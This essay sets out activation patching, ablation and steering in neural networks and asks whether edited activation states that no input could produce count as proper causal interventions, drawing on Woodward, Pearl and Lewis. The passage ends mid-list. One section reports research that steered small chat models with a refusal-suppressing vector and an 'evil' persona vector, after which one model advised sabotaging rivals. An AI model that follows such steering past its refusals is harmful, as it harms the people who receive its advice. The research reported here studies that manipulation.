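# Setting Neural Network Activations to Values No Input Could Produce, and Whether Interventions Must Be Possible

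## Activations, patches and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute. Much of its evidence comes from a kind of experiment called a patch. A researcher runs the network, overwrites some of the numbers inside it partway through, lets the rest of the computation finish as usual, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the overwritten part has some causal effect on the output.

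The input determines every activation in a trained network, so an edit can create a combination of activations that no input would produce. It is unclear what an experiment on such a state reveals about the network's normal behaviour, or whether it is a proper causal experiment. Philosophers of causation ask a more general version of the second question, whether a causal claim can rest on a manipulation that could never take place. James Woodward, whose account of causation interpretability researchers often cite, holds that the manipulation need only be well defined.

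### The forward pass and the residual stream

A neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights fixed during training, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function, and repeats the process many times. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and an activation is any number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes along the way. A common non-linear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit whose incoming sum is negative therefore contributes nothing to later steps, however large its outgoing weights are.

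Once training ends, a forward pass involves no randomness, so the same input always yields the same activations. Chatbots give varying answers because they draw each next word at random from the probabilities that the forward pass produces.

Nearly all recent language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back into it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers between them work on each position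 separately. A final step converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

The residual stream is an attractive place to experiment because layers pass information to each other only through it. It is also easy to edit, because a researcher can add vectors to it just as the network's own layers do.

### Kinds of patch

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the standard procedure with an example about landmarks. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a researcher wants to know which parts of the model supply the answer. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation, such as the output of a single MLP layer, with its value from the Louvre run. If the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer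 carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. The researcher then repeats the test for the other layers. Because the two prompts share the same language, grammar and general subject, the shift is hard to attribute to any of those.

A patch that copies an activation from the run on one input into the run on another is an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) would reserve the term "activation patch" for this kind. Other researchers use "patch" for any edit that overwrites or adds to an activation before the rest of the network computes as usual. The broad sense is more useful here because the same puzzle arises for all such edits.

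Zero ablation replaces an activation with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over some set of inputs. Both aim to remove whatever information the activation carries. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) add in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a neuron's default value may be far from zero. Ablation is less precise than an interchange. It can show that a component matters for something, but it disturbs everything the component encodes at once, whereas the Louvre patch changes the landmark and keeps the rest of the prompt the same.

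A steering vector is a fixed vector v that a researcher adds to an activation h, at a chosen strength α, in order to push the model's behaviour in some direction:

h ← h + αv

The usual way to compute v, described in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026), is to take two matched sets of responses, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, average the activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. In its experiments on emotion, *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) adds such a vector at three layers and at every token position, and again at each step of generation. Later layers process the shifted activations as they would any others, which is why patching works and why an edited run can continue smoothly from a state the network would never have reached.

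### Causal models and the do-operator

A causal model, as the term is used here, is a set of equations. Geiger and colleagues define it as a collection of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that gives the variable's value in terms of the others. A neural network fits this definition unusually well because anyone with access to its weights has all of its equations and can set any variable exactly, whereas economists have to guess at the equations that govern an economy. Mueller and colleagues accordingly treat a network's computation graph as a complete causal graph of how inputs become outputs.

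The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the standard account of what it means to intervene on such a model. Setting a variable X to the value x means replacing the equation that normally determines X with X = x and leaving every other equation unchanged. Pearl writes this operation as do(X = x). In a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects, it erases all the arrows that point into X. Overwriting an activation is this operation carried out in software. Steering instead keeps the old equation and adds a term to it, though on any single run the result is the same as setting the activation to the shifted value.

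Setting a variable is different from observing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer. Falling air pressure both lowers the reading and brings on a storm, so a low reading is good evidence that a storm is coming. Pushing the needle down by hand provides no such evidence, because the needle's position no longer depends on the air pressure. In Pearl's notation, the probability of a storm given a low reading is high, while its probability given do(low reading) is the same as it was before the intervention.

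### Interventions in Woodward's sense

Unlike Pearl's operation, Woodward's definition restricts how a variable comes to have its new value. The definition always concerns a pair of variables, a possible cause X and a possible effect Y, and requires that the change to X affect Y, if at all, only through X. Woodward spells this out in four requirements on I, which is whatever changes X.

1. I takes full control of X, so that X's usual causes no longer influence it.
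2. I does not reach Y by a route that avoids X. A drug trial can fail on this point if handing out the pill makes patients expect to recover and the expectation itself helps them, whatever the drug does.
3. I does not itself result from something that affects Y by another route. An experimenter who checks the air pressure and then moves the barometer needle to match would break this rule, because the pressure would still be driving both the needle and the storm.
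4. I leaves the other causes of Y at the values they already had, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

The four requirements don't refer to human beings or their choices, so a gust of wind could count as an intervention if it met them, and a careful scientist's action could fail to count.

Claims about what such changes would do are interventionist counterfactuals, of the form "if an intervention were to set X to x, Y would be y". On Woodward's view, these counterfactuals give causal claims their content. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y in the circumstances of interest. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner present patching as an application of this view to language models. Their definition requires a *possible* intervention on X that changes Y while everything else stays fixed. The word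 "possible" rarely causes trouble for a drug or a barometer, but it can for activations, as a network small enough to work by hand shows.

### A toy network

The network has one input, x, which is either 0 or 1. It has two internal activations, h1 and h2, and one output, y:

h1 = x

h2 = x

y = h1 + 10 × ReLU(h1 − h2 − 0.5)

When x is 0, both activations are 0, and when x is 1, both are 1. In either case the ReLU receives −0.5 and returns 0, so the network always copies its input x to its output y unless someone edits it.

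If we run the network with x = 0 and set h1 to 1, h2 still follows its own equation and stays at 0. The ReLU receives 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and multiplying its output by 10 gives 5, so y = 1 + 5 = 6.

| x | Edit | h1 | h2 | Output of the ReLU | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | h1 set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 | h1 set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
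| 1 | h2 set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 | h2 set to its mean, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 added to both h1 and h2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The edit that produces the 6 takes the value h1 has whenever x is 1 and copies it into the run on x = 0. This is an interchange intervention of the same kind as the Louvre patch. In that run h2 stays at 0, the value it has whenever x is 0. Each value occurs on some input, but no input gives h1 = 1 together with h2 = 0, because both activations copy x. The state is jointly unreachable, which is one of several ways an activation can be impossible for any input to produce.

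Anyone who observes h1 = 1 in the unedited network can infer that x is 1, and therefore that h2 and y are 1. As with the barometer, the inference from h1 to x fails if h1 is set to 1 while x is 0, and the output differs accordingly.

A researcher might suspect that the network passes x to y through h1, in which case y should follow whatever value h1 is given. Setting h1 to 0 while x is 1 matches this prediction, since y falls to 0. No input produces the resulting pair of activations, so an unreachable state does not always give a strange result. Setting h1 to 1 while x is 0 should give 1 but gives 6. The two standard ablations of h2 also disagree. Zero ablation on x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 6, which suggests that h2 is very important, while mean ablation leaves the output unchanged on both inputs, which suggests that h2 does nothing. A steering vector made in the usual way causes no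 trouble at strength 1. The average activations for x = 1 and x = 0 differ by 1 in both h1 and h2, and adding this difference to the run on x = 0 reproduces the ordinary state for x = 1.

The 6 comes from the ReLU term, which is zero on every input and becomes nonzero only under certain edits. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such a part a hidden pathway, and they built a small ReLU circuit with the same property. If the factor of 10 in the toy network were 1,000, the patched output would be 501, and if it were 0, the patched output would be the expected 1. Neither change would affect what the network does with either input. Training on those two inputs would never adjust the factor, because the term it multiplies is always zero.

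The equations imply that y would be 6 if h1 were 1 while x was 0, and anyone can confirm this by running the edit. But the equations don't settle whether the edit is a legitimate intervention, given that the unedited network can never have h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 at once. If it is legitimate, it is still unclear what we can learn from the 6 about a network that only outputs 0 or 1.

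## What makes an activation value unreachable

Activations can be unreachable for several different reasons, and the toy network illustrates only one. One patch may create a state that the network's arithmetic rules out, while another may create a state that otherwise occurs only when a user makes a typing error. A critic who calls a patch impossible could mean either, and one objection is much more serious than the other.

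A state is reachable if some permitted input produces it when nobody edits the network. Reachability therefore depends on which inputs are permitted, and more states are reachable if any string of tokens is allowed than if only ordinary text is.

### Six cases

Some values lie outside the range of the function that computes them. A ReLU never returns a negative number, so no prompt can make a ReLU unit output −2, whatever the network's weights. Attention has a similar limit. For each token position, an attention layer takes a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it. The layer divides a set of positive numbers by their total to get the attention weights, so they always sum to one. If these weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a researcher sets the first to 0 without rescaling the others, they sum to 0.3, which no input can produce. Layer normalisation imposes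 a less obvious limit, which Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) point out in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*. It rescales a vector to a standard length. In networks that apply it after adding a layer's output to the residual stream, every resulting vector lies on one fixed surface, so a patch that moves the vector off that surface creates a state no input can produce.

Other edits contradict a definition. The residual stream, for example, is defined as a running sum. Suppose that, for one coordinate, the embedding contributes 2 and the two layers so far contribute 1 and 4, which makes 7. If a researcher changes the 7 to 10 and leaves the three contributions alone, the stream no longer equals their sum. Some other prompt may produce 10, but no prompt can produce it from 2, 1 and 4. The software permits the edit because it stores the running total separately and later layers use only the total.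 Adding a steering vector to the stream always creates this mismatch. Whether the mismatch is a contradiction depends on whether the stream counts as a quantity in its own right or only as shorthand for its parts.

A vector can also satisfy every range and definition without any prompt producing it. Prompts are strings of tokens from a fixed list, so they change in discrete steps, whereas a vector can change by any amount. Suppose a model accepts only one token at a time from a vocabulary of three, and the tokens produce the vectors (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2). No prompt produces (0.5, 0.5), even though the network's functions don't rule it out. That vector might be reachable with different weights, or if the model accepted inputs between two tokens.

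Jointly unreachable combinations, like the one in the toy network, also occur in language models. A model might have one activation that is high only at the first token of a prompt and another that is high only when the previous word was "not". Both high values are common, but the first token has no previous word, so no prompt produces both at the same token. Grant and colleagues use a related term, "divergent", for a patched representation that lies outside the natural states for the class of inputs the researcher wants to imitate. A state can therefore be divergent for one class even though inputs from another class produce it.

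Some activation states can be produced only by gibberish prompts, so whether they count as reachable depends on whether any string of tokens is permitted or only natural text. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes a search for prompts that make a chosen neuron as active as possible. One neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, responds to phrases that introduce examples, and the search found strings such as "so for eged example" that activate it strongly. Across the neurons tested, the search consistently produced higher activations than the best examples in a dataset of ordinary text. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) instead examines odd prompts optimized to have the same effect on the output as natural ones. In a small model trained on children's stories, a string beginning "Bee Squeak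 Dickie paw" had roughly the same effect as a sentence about a boy called Tom playing in the grass. Although the outputs were similar, the activations differed enough that a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart with high accuracy from a small subset of them.

Finally, a state may be reachable but rare. The example neuron in Pythia-12B also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple". People do type this, so the state occurs in ordinary use, but Thompson and colleagues note that a researcher would have to scan a large dataset to find it. If a state doesn't appear in a sample of activations, that is therefore weak evidence that it is unreachable.

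### Different prompts, different vectors

Most of the mathematical work concerns vectors that no prompt produces, and it starts from a result about the vectors that prompts do produce. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if training starts from random weights, then with probability one every prompt up to the model's maximum length has its own final vector at the last token. The function from prompts to these vectors is then injective, meaning that it never gives the same output for two different inputs. This holds even though transformers contain many steps that discard information, such as normalisation.

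Their proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the network's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. If the network uses smooth activation functions, h is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of hitting. A single setting of the weights that keeps the two prompts apart is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, switching off everything but the embeddings keeps them apart. If they differ earlier, an attention head can be set to copy information from the first position where they disagree. Random starting weights therefore avoid collisions, and Nikolaou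 and colleagues show that gradient descent cannot move a continuous distribution of weights onto a set of measure zero in a finite number of steps. Exceptions would have to be built deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

In experiments consistent with this, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts in several models, about five billion pairs, and found no pair closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

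They also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its activations. The activation vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens there until one reproduces that vector. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

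Because of injectivity, an interchange intervention at one position in a transformer normally produces a jointly unreachable set of activations, even though the copied vector comes from a real prompt. Suppose a researcher copies the whole residual vector at the last token from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run, somewhere above the first layer. Almost surely, only the Louvre prompt produces that vector. The vectors at the earlier positions still come from the Colosseum prompt, so no prompt produces the combination. The researcher can avoid this in the later computation by copying the vectors at every position in a layer, but from that layer on the model is just processing the Louvre prompt.

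Injectivity doesn't determine which vectors a prompt can produce. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that a strictly invertible function must also be surjective, meaning that every possible output comes from some input. Language models are invertible only in the restricted sense that a state can be traced back to its prompt if a prompt produced it.

### Steering vectors and the gaps between prompts

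Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask whether the states that steering produces ever coincide with states that a prompt produces. They consider a steering vector v added at every token position with strength λ, so that each steered state depends on the current token and on the steered states before it:

r̃ᵢ = F(r̃₁, …, r̃ᵢ₋₁, sᵢ; θ) + λv

F is the network's ordinary computation up to the chosen layer. The vectors F can produce form a countable set, meaning we could in principle list them one after another, because we could list all the prompts. The space of real-valued vectors is too large to list. The reachable vectors are isolated points in that space, and no prompt produces the vectors between them.

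If the steering vector v is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that a steered state matches a natural one is zero. A match requires v to equal the difference between two natural states, and there are only countably many such differences.

The proof needs an extra condition for real steering vectors because researchers compute them from the model's own activations. If one set of examples held only the Louvre prompt and the other only the Colosseum prompt, the steering vector would be the Louvre state minus the Colosseum state, and adding it at strength 1 to the Colosseum state would give exactly the Louvre state. Mishra and colleagues therefore require at least two prompts in each set, then reuse the earlier proof. The difference between two averages of activations is a real-analytic function of the weights, so the squared distance between a steered state and any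 given natural state is too. They construct one setting of the weights where that distance is above zero, which implies that the two states coincide with probability zero. This covers one pair of prompts at a time, but there are only countably many pairs, and countably many events of probability zero have total probability zero, so the steered state almost surely matches no prompt's natural state.

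One can always force a match with a chosen natural state at one position by using the exact difference between that state and the state being steered as the steering vector. In their last theorem, Mishra and colleagues prove that if the same vector is also applied at the next position, the steered and natural runs almost surely differ there. Matching a prompt over a whole sequence would therefore require a separate coincidence at every token.

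The theorems assume smooth activation functions, random starting weights and exact real-number arithmetic. The theorem about averaged vectors also assumes that the example prompts are not all the same length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Mishra and colleagues believe all practical example sets meet these two conditions. The token condition, as stated, fails for chat models because they wrap every message in a template. Akar (2026) notes in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* that the template tokens between the user's message and the reply are the same for every prompt. This gap can probably be fixed, since a token common to both sets tends to cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

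The theorems also depend on prompts being strings of tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab show what happens if a user can feed the network any embedding vectors at all, including ones that correspond to no token. Most modern transformers normalise the input to each layer and add the layer's output back to the original, so a layer computes

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

where LN is the normalisation. To reach a target y, one needs an x with x = y − f(LN(x)). Normalised vectors have limited length, so f(LN(x)) is bounded, and the right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies to any continuous map from a ball into itself, then guarantees that a suitable x exists. Since every layer can reach every target, so can a stack of them. The unreachability of a steered state is thus partly a fact about the keyboard, so to speak, and not only about the network.

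### The inversion test

Mishra and colleagues also ran SIPIT on steered activations. They used three small chat models, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with roughly half a billion to a billion parameters each. They steered the models with two vectors, one that suppresses refusals and one that gives the model an "evil" persona, and tested each vector on ten prompts. SIPIT recovered the prompts from natural activations in all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time because no token in the vocabulary produced a matching vector.

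This failure is weaker evidence than it may seem. The state at the first position depends on a single token, so a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens yields only about 128,000 possible vectors. SIPIT can check them all, but any shift larger than rounding error would leave it without a match, even a shift that had no effect on the output. The test also compares each steered state only with natural states at the same position, so the theorems are needed to rule out matches from longer or shorter prompts.

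The researchers then took the nearest token at each position instead of requiring an exact match. This usually rebuilt the original prompt word for word, and otherwise came close. Even at high strengths, steering had moved the states away from their starting points but not towards those of any other token. When one prompt asked how to get ahead quickly in a career, the steered model recommended sabotaging rivals. The search recovered the same question from the steered activations, but the unedited model answered it with the usual advice about goals, skills and contacts. The nearest prompt the search found therefore did not reproduce the steered behaviour, which is more informative than the lack of an exact match.

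### Why exact unreachability proves little

If the reachable vectors are isolated points in a continuous space, then almost every vector is unreachable. Adding a billionth to one coordinate of an activation that a real prompt produces will almost surely give a vector that no prompt produces. Nobody would reject an experiment for that reason, because a neural network computes a continuous function, so a small enough edit to a natural state changes the output by an arbitrarily small amount. In the toy network, setting h1 to 1.001 while x is 1 creates an unreachable state and changes the output from 1 to 1.001.

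Nikolaou and colleagues prove a similar result for SIPIT, their method of recovering prompts. Given the preceding tokens, let Δ be the smallest distance between the vectors that any two candidate tokens would produce at the next position. If the error in the vector at that position is smaller than Δ/2, SIPIT still finds the right token. A vector with such an error is almost surely unreachable, but it still identifies a single token.

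Continuity guarantees that a safe neighbourhood exists, but not that it is large. Experiments on language models suggest that it often is. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) finds that slightly rotating a natural residual-stream activation, while keeping its length fixed, has little effect on later layers, though the activation can be rotated further in some directions than in others. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moves gradually from one prompt's activations to another's and finds that the output barely changes for a while, then shifts sharply at a boundary. These boundaries become sharper in larger models and as training goes on. A small edit near a boundary could therefore change the output substantially, whether or not the resulting state is reachable.

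The theorems also treat activations as exact real numbers, while computers store them with limited precision. A vector with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, so at most 2^65,536 different vectors exist. A vocabulary of 2^17 (131,072) tokens, close to the size of Llama-3.1-8B's, allows 2^(17n) prompts of n tokens.

| Prompt length in tokens | Number of prompts of that length | Compared with 2^65,536 vectors |
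|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2^17,000 | at most one vector in 2^48,536 is reachable |
| 3,855 | 2^65,535 | half as many prompts as vectors |
| 3,856 | 2^65,552 | 65,536 times as many prompts as vectors |

There are fewer prompts of up to 3,855 tokens than there are vectors, so prompts within that length must leave some vectors unreached. If longer prompts are allowed, counting alone can't show that any vector is unreachable. It also can't show that every vector is reachable, because many prompts may share one vector while other vectors have none. If a model accepts prompts long enough that they outnumber the vectors, some prompts must share a vector, so the mapping from prompts to vectors can't be strictly injective.

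Collisions seem to be rare at the precision models normally use. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found none among sampled prompts when activations were stored in 8 bits, and a few when they were stored in 4 bits. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover rounding, although a version of Llama with its weights rounded to 4 bits gave similar results in the inversion test.

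The count is different when the vectors at all positions in a layer are taken together. Each additional token multiplies the number of prompts by 2^17 but the number of possible combinations of vectors by 2^65,536. Nearly all combinations are therefore unreachable at every prompt length, with or without rounding. This result is much more robust than the one for single vectors, but neither accounts for distance from natural values. A combination that differs from a natural one only in its last stored digit still counts as unreachable.

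It is more useful to ask whether some prompt produces a state within a small distance ε of the patched one, where ε is small enough that the rest of the network behaves the same way with either. Mishra and colleagues leave this approximate reachability to future work. A patch can also have the same effect as some prompt, however far apart the two states are. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) gives equations for when shifting a single token's state produces the same attention-layer update as a longer prompt would, for a given state at the current position. In Akar's experiments, a search for text to add to the prompt nearly reproduced the behaviour of a steering vector that makes a model answer in German, while the distance to the steered activations shrank at first and then levelled off before reaching zero. A prompt can therefore produce a behaviour even if no prompt can produce the exact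 state that first caused it.

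## Woodward's condition that an intervention be well defined

Whether a patch to an unreachable state counts as an intervention depends on what "possible" means in the definition of an intervention. Woodward uses a weak sense, in which a change can count as an intervention even if nothing in the universe could bring it about, as long as we can describe it coherently and work out what would follow.

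### How Woodward words the condition

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward counts X as a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while the other variables stay fixed. Later in the book, in a passage Marcellesi quotes in *Interventionism*, he explains that "possible" means "logically or conceptually possible". This applies to the whole process of changing X, not only to X's new value. For example, we must be able to conceive of something moving a barometer needle without affecting the weather by another route, not just of the needle pointing somewhere else.

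In an earlier version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Woodward suggested that a causal claim can make sense even if the relevant intervention is causally impossible, provided we have "some principled basis" for saying what would happen under it. He also warned that if we allow more and more suppositions that break the laws of nature, they eventually become too unclear for us to learn anything about causation from them. He left open whether causal claims become unclear at the same point, as we would expect if his theory is complete.

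The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has the most detailed version of the condition. An intervention is possible if a well-grounded scientific theory, together with its mathematics, lets us describe the intervention coherently and determine what would happen if it took place. Woodward calls this conceptual or mathematical coherence, and he concedes that the notion is not as clear as one would like.

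The 2003 wording is easier to satisfy than the current one. The supposition that a spell made a stone conscious could satisfy the 2003 wording, since it may involve no contradiction. It would fail the current one, because no theory lets us work out what the stone would do next.

Taken literally, the current wording also makes possibility depend on which theories people have. It implies that nobody before Newton could coherently suppose a change in the moon's pull. Woodward probably doesn't mean this. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright accuses him of confusing causation with one way of testing for it, and he replies that causal claims have truth values whenever the corresponding counterfactuals do, whether or not anyone can carry out the intervention. It is more natural to treat a good theory as evidence that a counterfactual has a definite answer.

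### Why physical possibility is too strict

Woodward does not require that the laws of nature permit the intervention, because this would rule out well-established causal claims, such as that the moon's gravity causes the tides. An intervention on the moon's pull must affect the tides only through that pull, and there may be no physical process that does this. Any body massive enough to drag the moon into a different orbit would also pull on the sea directly.

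Newton's theory nevertheless lets us calculate what would happen if only the moon's pull changed. Tide-raising force falls with the cube of distance, so a moon twice as far away would exert one-eighth of its present force. We can calculate this whether or not anything could move the moon without side effects, and for Woodward that is enough to support the causal claim. Similar reasoning applies to the very early universe, when no experimenter could have existed because it was too hot for atoms.

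Determinism makes the strict requirement even less attractive. If the laws and the past together fix everything that happens, an intervention that doesn't occur could not have occurred given that past. Glynn points out in *Of Miracles and Interventions* that such an intervention is therefore miraculous relative to the actual laws and initial conditions. If interventions had to be consistent with both, no unperformed experiment in a deterministic world would count as possible. Whether smoking causes cancer would then depend on which experiments people happened to carry out.

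### Setting a variable with and without a possibility constraint

Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes two notions of intervention. A setting intervention is Pearl's do-operation, which sets a variable to a new value whether or not anything could bring that value about. A possibility-constrained intervention must also be possible in some stated, non-trivial sense, and Woodward prefers the sense given by the coherence test above. Under either notion, X causes Y if an intervention that changes the value of X also changes Y.

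Setting is simpler because it avoids the question of what "possible" means. Woodward accepts this as a reason to prefer it, but thinks the constrained notion gives better answers about some causal claims.

The two notions give the same result for the moon and the tides. Under the setting notion, we imagine a different gravitational force and calculate the new tides. Woodward's constraint also requires us to check first that the supposition is coherent and has a definite answer. Under Newton's theory it meets both conditions, so we reach the same conclusion.

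They also agree about an idealisation that physicists often use, in which an object receives a finite push in no time at all. The push is represented by the Dirac delta, δ(t), which is zero at every instant except t = 0 and has a total area of 1. If the force is F(t) = J δ(t), Newton's second law gives a sudden change in velocity of

Δv = J / m

where m is the object's mass. A 2-kilogram ball that receives a push of 6 newton-seconds would instantly speed up by 3 metres per second. Presumably no real force could do this, since it would have to be infinitely strong for an infinitely short time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward uses this case to show that a physically impossible supposition can still support sensible counterfactuals.

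No ordinary function can fit the description above, because the area under a function that is zero everywhere except at one point is 0, not 1. The theory of distributions avoids this contradiction by defining δ through its effect on other functions inside an integral, which provides the coherent description that Woodward's test requires.

### Changing a raven into a kitten

Woodward's next example is a variable "animal", whose values are lizard, kitten and raven. We can write an equation linking this variable to whether the animal is warm-blooded. Setting the variable to "kitten" instead of "lizard" changes the result from cold-blooded to warm-blooded, so on the setting notion, being a kitten causes warm-bloodedness. The same reasoning implies that being a raven causes blackness.

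A possibility constraint blocks both conclusions. To change a variable's value, the same individual must be able to have first one value and then the other, and we have no coherent idea of how one animal could be a raven and then a kitten. Replacing the raven with a kitten would put a different animal in the cage without changing the raven's species. By contrast, we understand what it would mean for the moon's orbit to be different, even if no physical process could change the orbit cleanly.

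Some philosophers find it obvious that being a raven can cause an animal to be black, so they will think the constraint gives the wrong answer. Others, such as the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, regard causal claims about things that cannot be manipulated even in principle as defective or unclear. Woodward suggests that people who share this view should replace the claim about ravens with one about the genes and biochemical pathways that produce the pigment. Researchers can coherently suppose that these are changed, and the new claim is also more informative.

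### Matter, geometry and entangled particles

In physics, the two notions can conflict even when the equations are exact. General relativity relates the stress-energy tensor, which describes the density and flow of energy and momentum, to the metric, which determines distances and durations in spacetime. Under the setting notion, we can choose different values for the stress-energy tensor, add suitable initial and boundary conditions, and calculate the corresponding metric. This seems to imply that stress-energy causes the geometry of spacetime.

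Woodward thinks one can reasonably deny this, because specifying the stress-energy tensor already requires the metric. For a simple fluid, in units where the speed of light is 1, the tensor is

T_μν = (ρ + p) u_μ u_ν + p g_μν

where ρ is the energy density, p is the pressure, u is the fluid's velocity and g is the metric. The metric appears on the right-hand side. Even the density depends on it, since energy per cubic metre means nothing until something determines what a cubic metre is. We therefore can't first change T and then see what happens to g as a separate effect. On Woodward's constrained notion, no intervention on the tensor with respect to the metric meets his four requirements, so the relationship is lawful but not causal.

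This is consistent with his treatment of the moon, although an intervention on the moon's pull may also be unable to meet the requirements in practice. Newton's theory lets us describe a change in the moon's pull with no other massive body present, but general relativity gives us no way to describe the stress-energy tensor without a metric. The obstacle in general relativity is therefore part of the theory itself, which makes it the more serious kind of impossibility for Woodward's purposes.

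Entangled particles present a different problem. Physicists can prepare two particles so that measuring both spins along the same axis always gives one up and one down. A conservation law links the two results. If we set one spin to "up" and use that law to calculate the other, we get "down", which suggests that the first spin causes the second.

Experimenters can't use the link in this way. They can measure a particle, but they can't choose the result. They can force its spin to point up, but this breaks the correlation. The no-signalling theorems of quantum mechanics prove that nothing done to one particle can change the statistics of measurements on the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a possibility-constrained account can therefore deny that the relationship is causal. Most physicists would agree, though philosophers still dispute the matter.

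If the setting notion goes wrong here, the mistake is to assume that the conservation law would still connect the results after someone had forced one of them. Forcing a particle's spin to point up is a coherent idea, whereas in the raven case we can't even describe the intervention. Woodward's constraint seems to combine at least two requirements: the supposed change must make sense, and an intervention must be able to use the relationship to change Y.

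### Reading an equation backwards

So far, I have assumed that the setting notion at least gives the right answer about the tides. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock pointed out to Woodward that this may be too generous. Suppose that, in some convenient units, the height of the tide B is twice the moon's pull M:

B = 2M

If we set M to 5, B becomes 10, and we conclude that the moon affects the tides. But we can rearrange the same equation as M = B/2. Setting B to 10 then gives M = 5, and by the same reasoning we would conclude that the tides affect the moon's pull. Both calculations are correct, so we can't tell from calculation alone which variable is the cause.

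In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Woodward answers that a possibility constraint can distinguish the two equations. Some possible interventions on the moon's pull would change the tides, but a possible intervention on the tides, such as building a barrier across an estuary, would not change the moon's pull. The equation with B on the left is therefore the correct causal representation. The tides do push the moon outwards by about 4 centimetres a year, but this is a separate process and far too small to match the rearranged equation.

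The same difficulty arises if we treat the entire universe as one system. Given deterministic laws, we can suppose that its state today is different and calculate its state tomorrow. Many such laws also let us calculate what its state would have been yesterday, but we wouldn't conclude that today's state causes yesterday's. Pearl writes that if a model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing is left outside to intervene. Woodward notes that Pearl seems to rely here on more than the bare setting notion, which would let us choose a new state for the universe and calculate what follows.

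A defender of setting interventions can reply that in Pearl's causal models, unlike in ordinary algebra, each equation belongs to the variable on its left, and the modeller may not rearrange it. This avoids the problem only because the modeller has already decided which variables are causes, and it doesn't explain what makes that decision correct. In a neural network the direction is rarely in doubt, because the program computes the activations in a known order.

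### Lewis's small miracles

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), David Lewis had already proposed a different way to evaluate counterfactuals that break the laws of nature. On his account, "if A were true, C would be true" holds if some possible world where both are true is more similar to ours than any world where A is true and C is false. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. It is difficult to say which similarities matter.

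Lewis's main example is the claim that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. The philosopher Kit Fine had objected that a world where Nixon presses the button and the signal mysteriously fails is much more like ours than one that ends in nuclear war. Lewis's reply was to rank the relevant considerations in order of importance:

1. Avoid large, widespread and varied violations of the actual laws.
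2. Preserve an exact match with the actual world over as much of space and time as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

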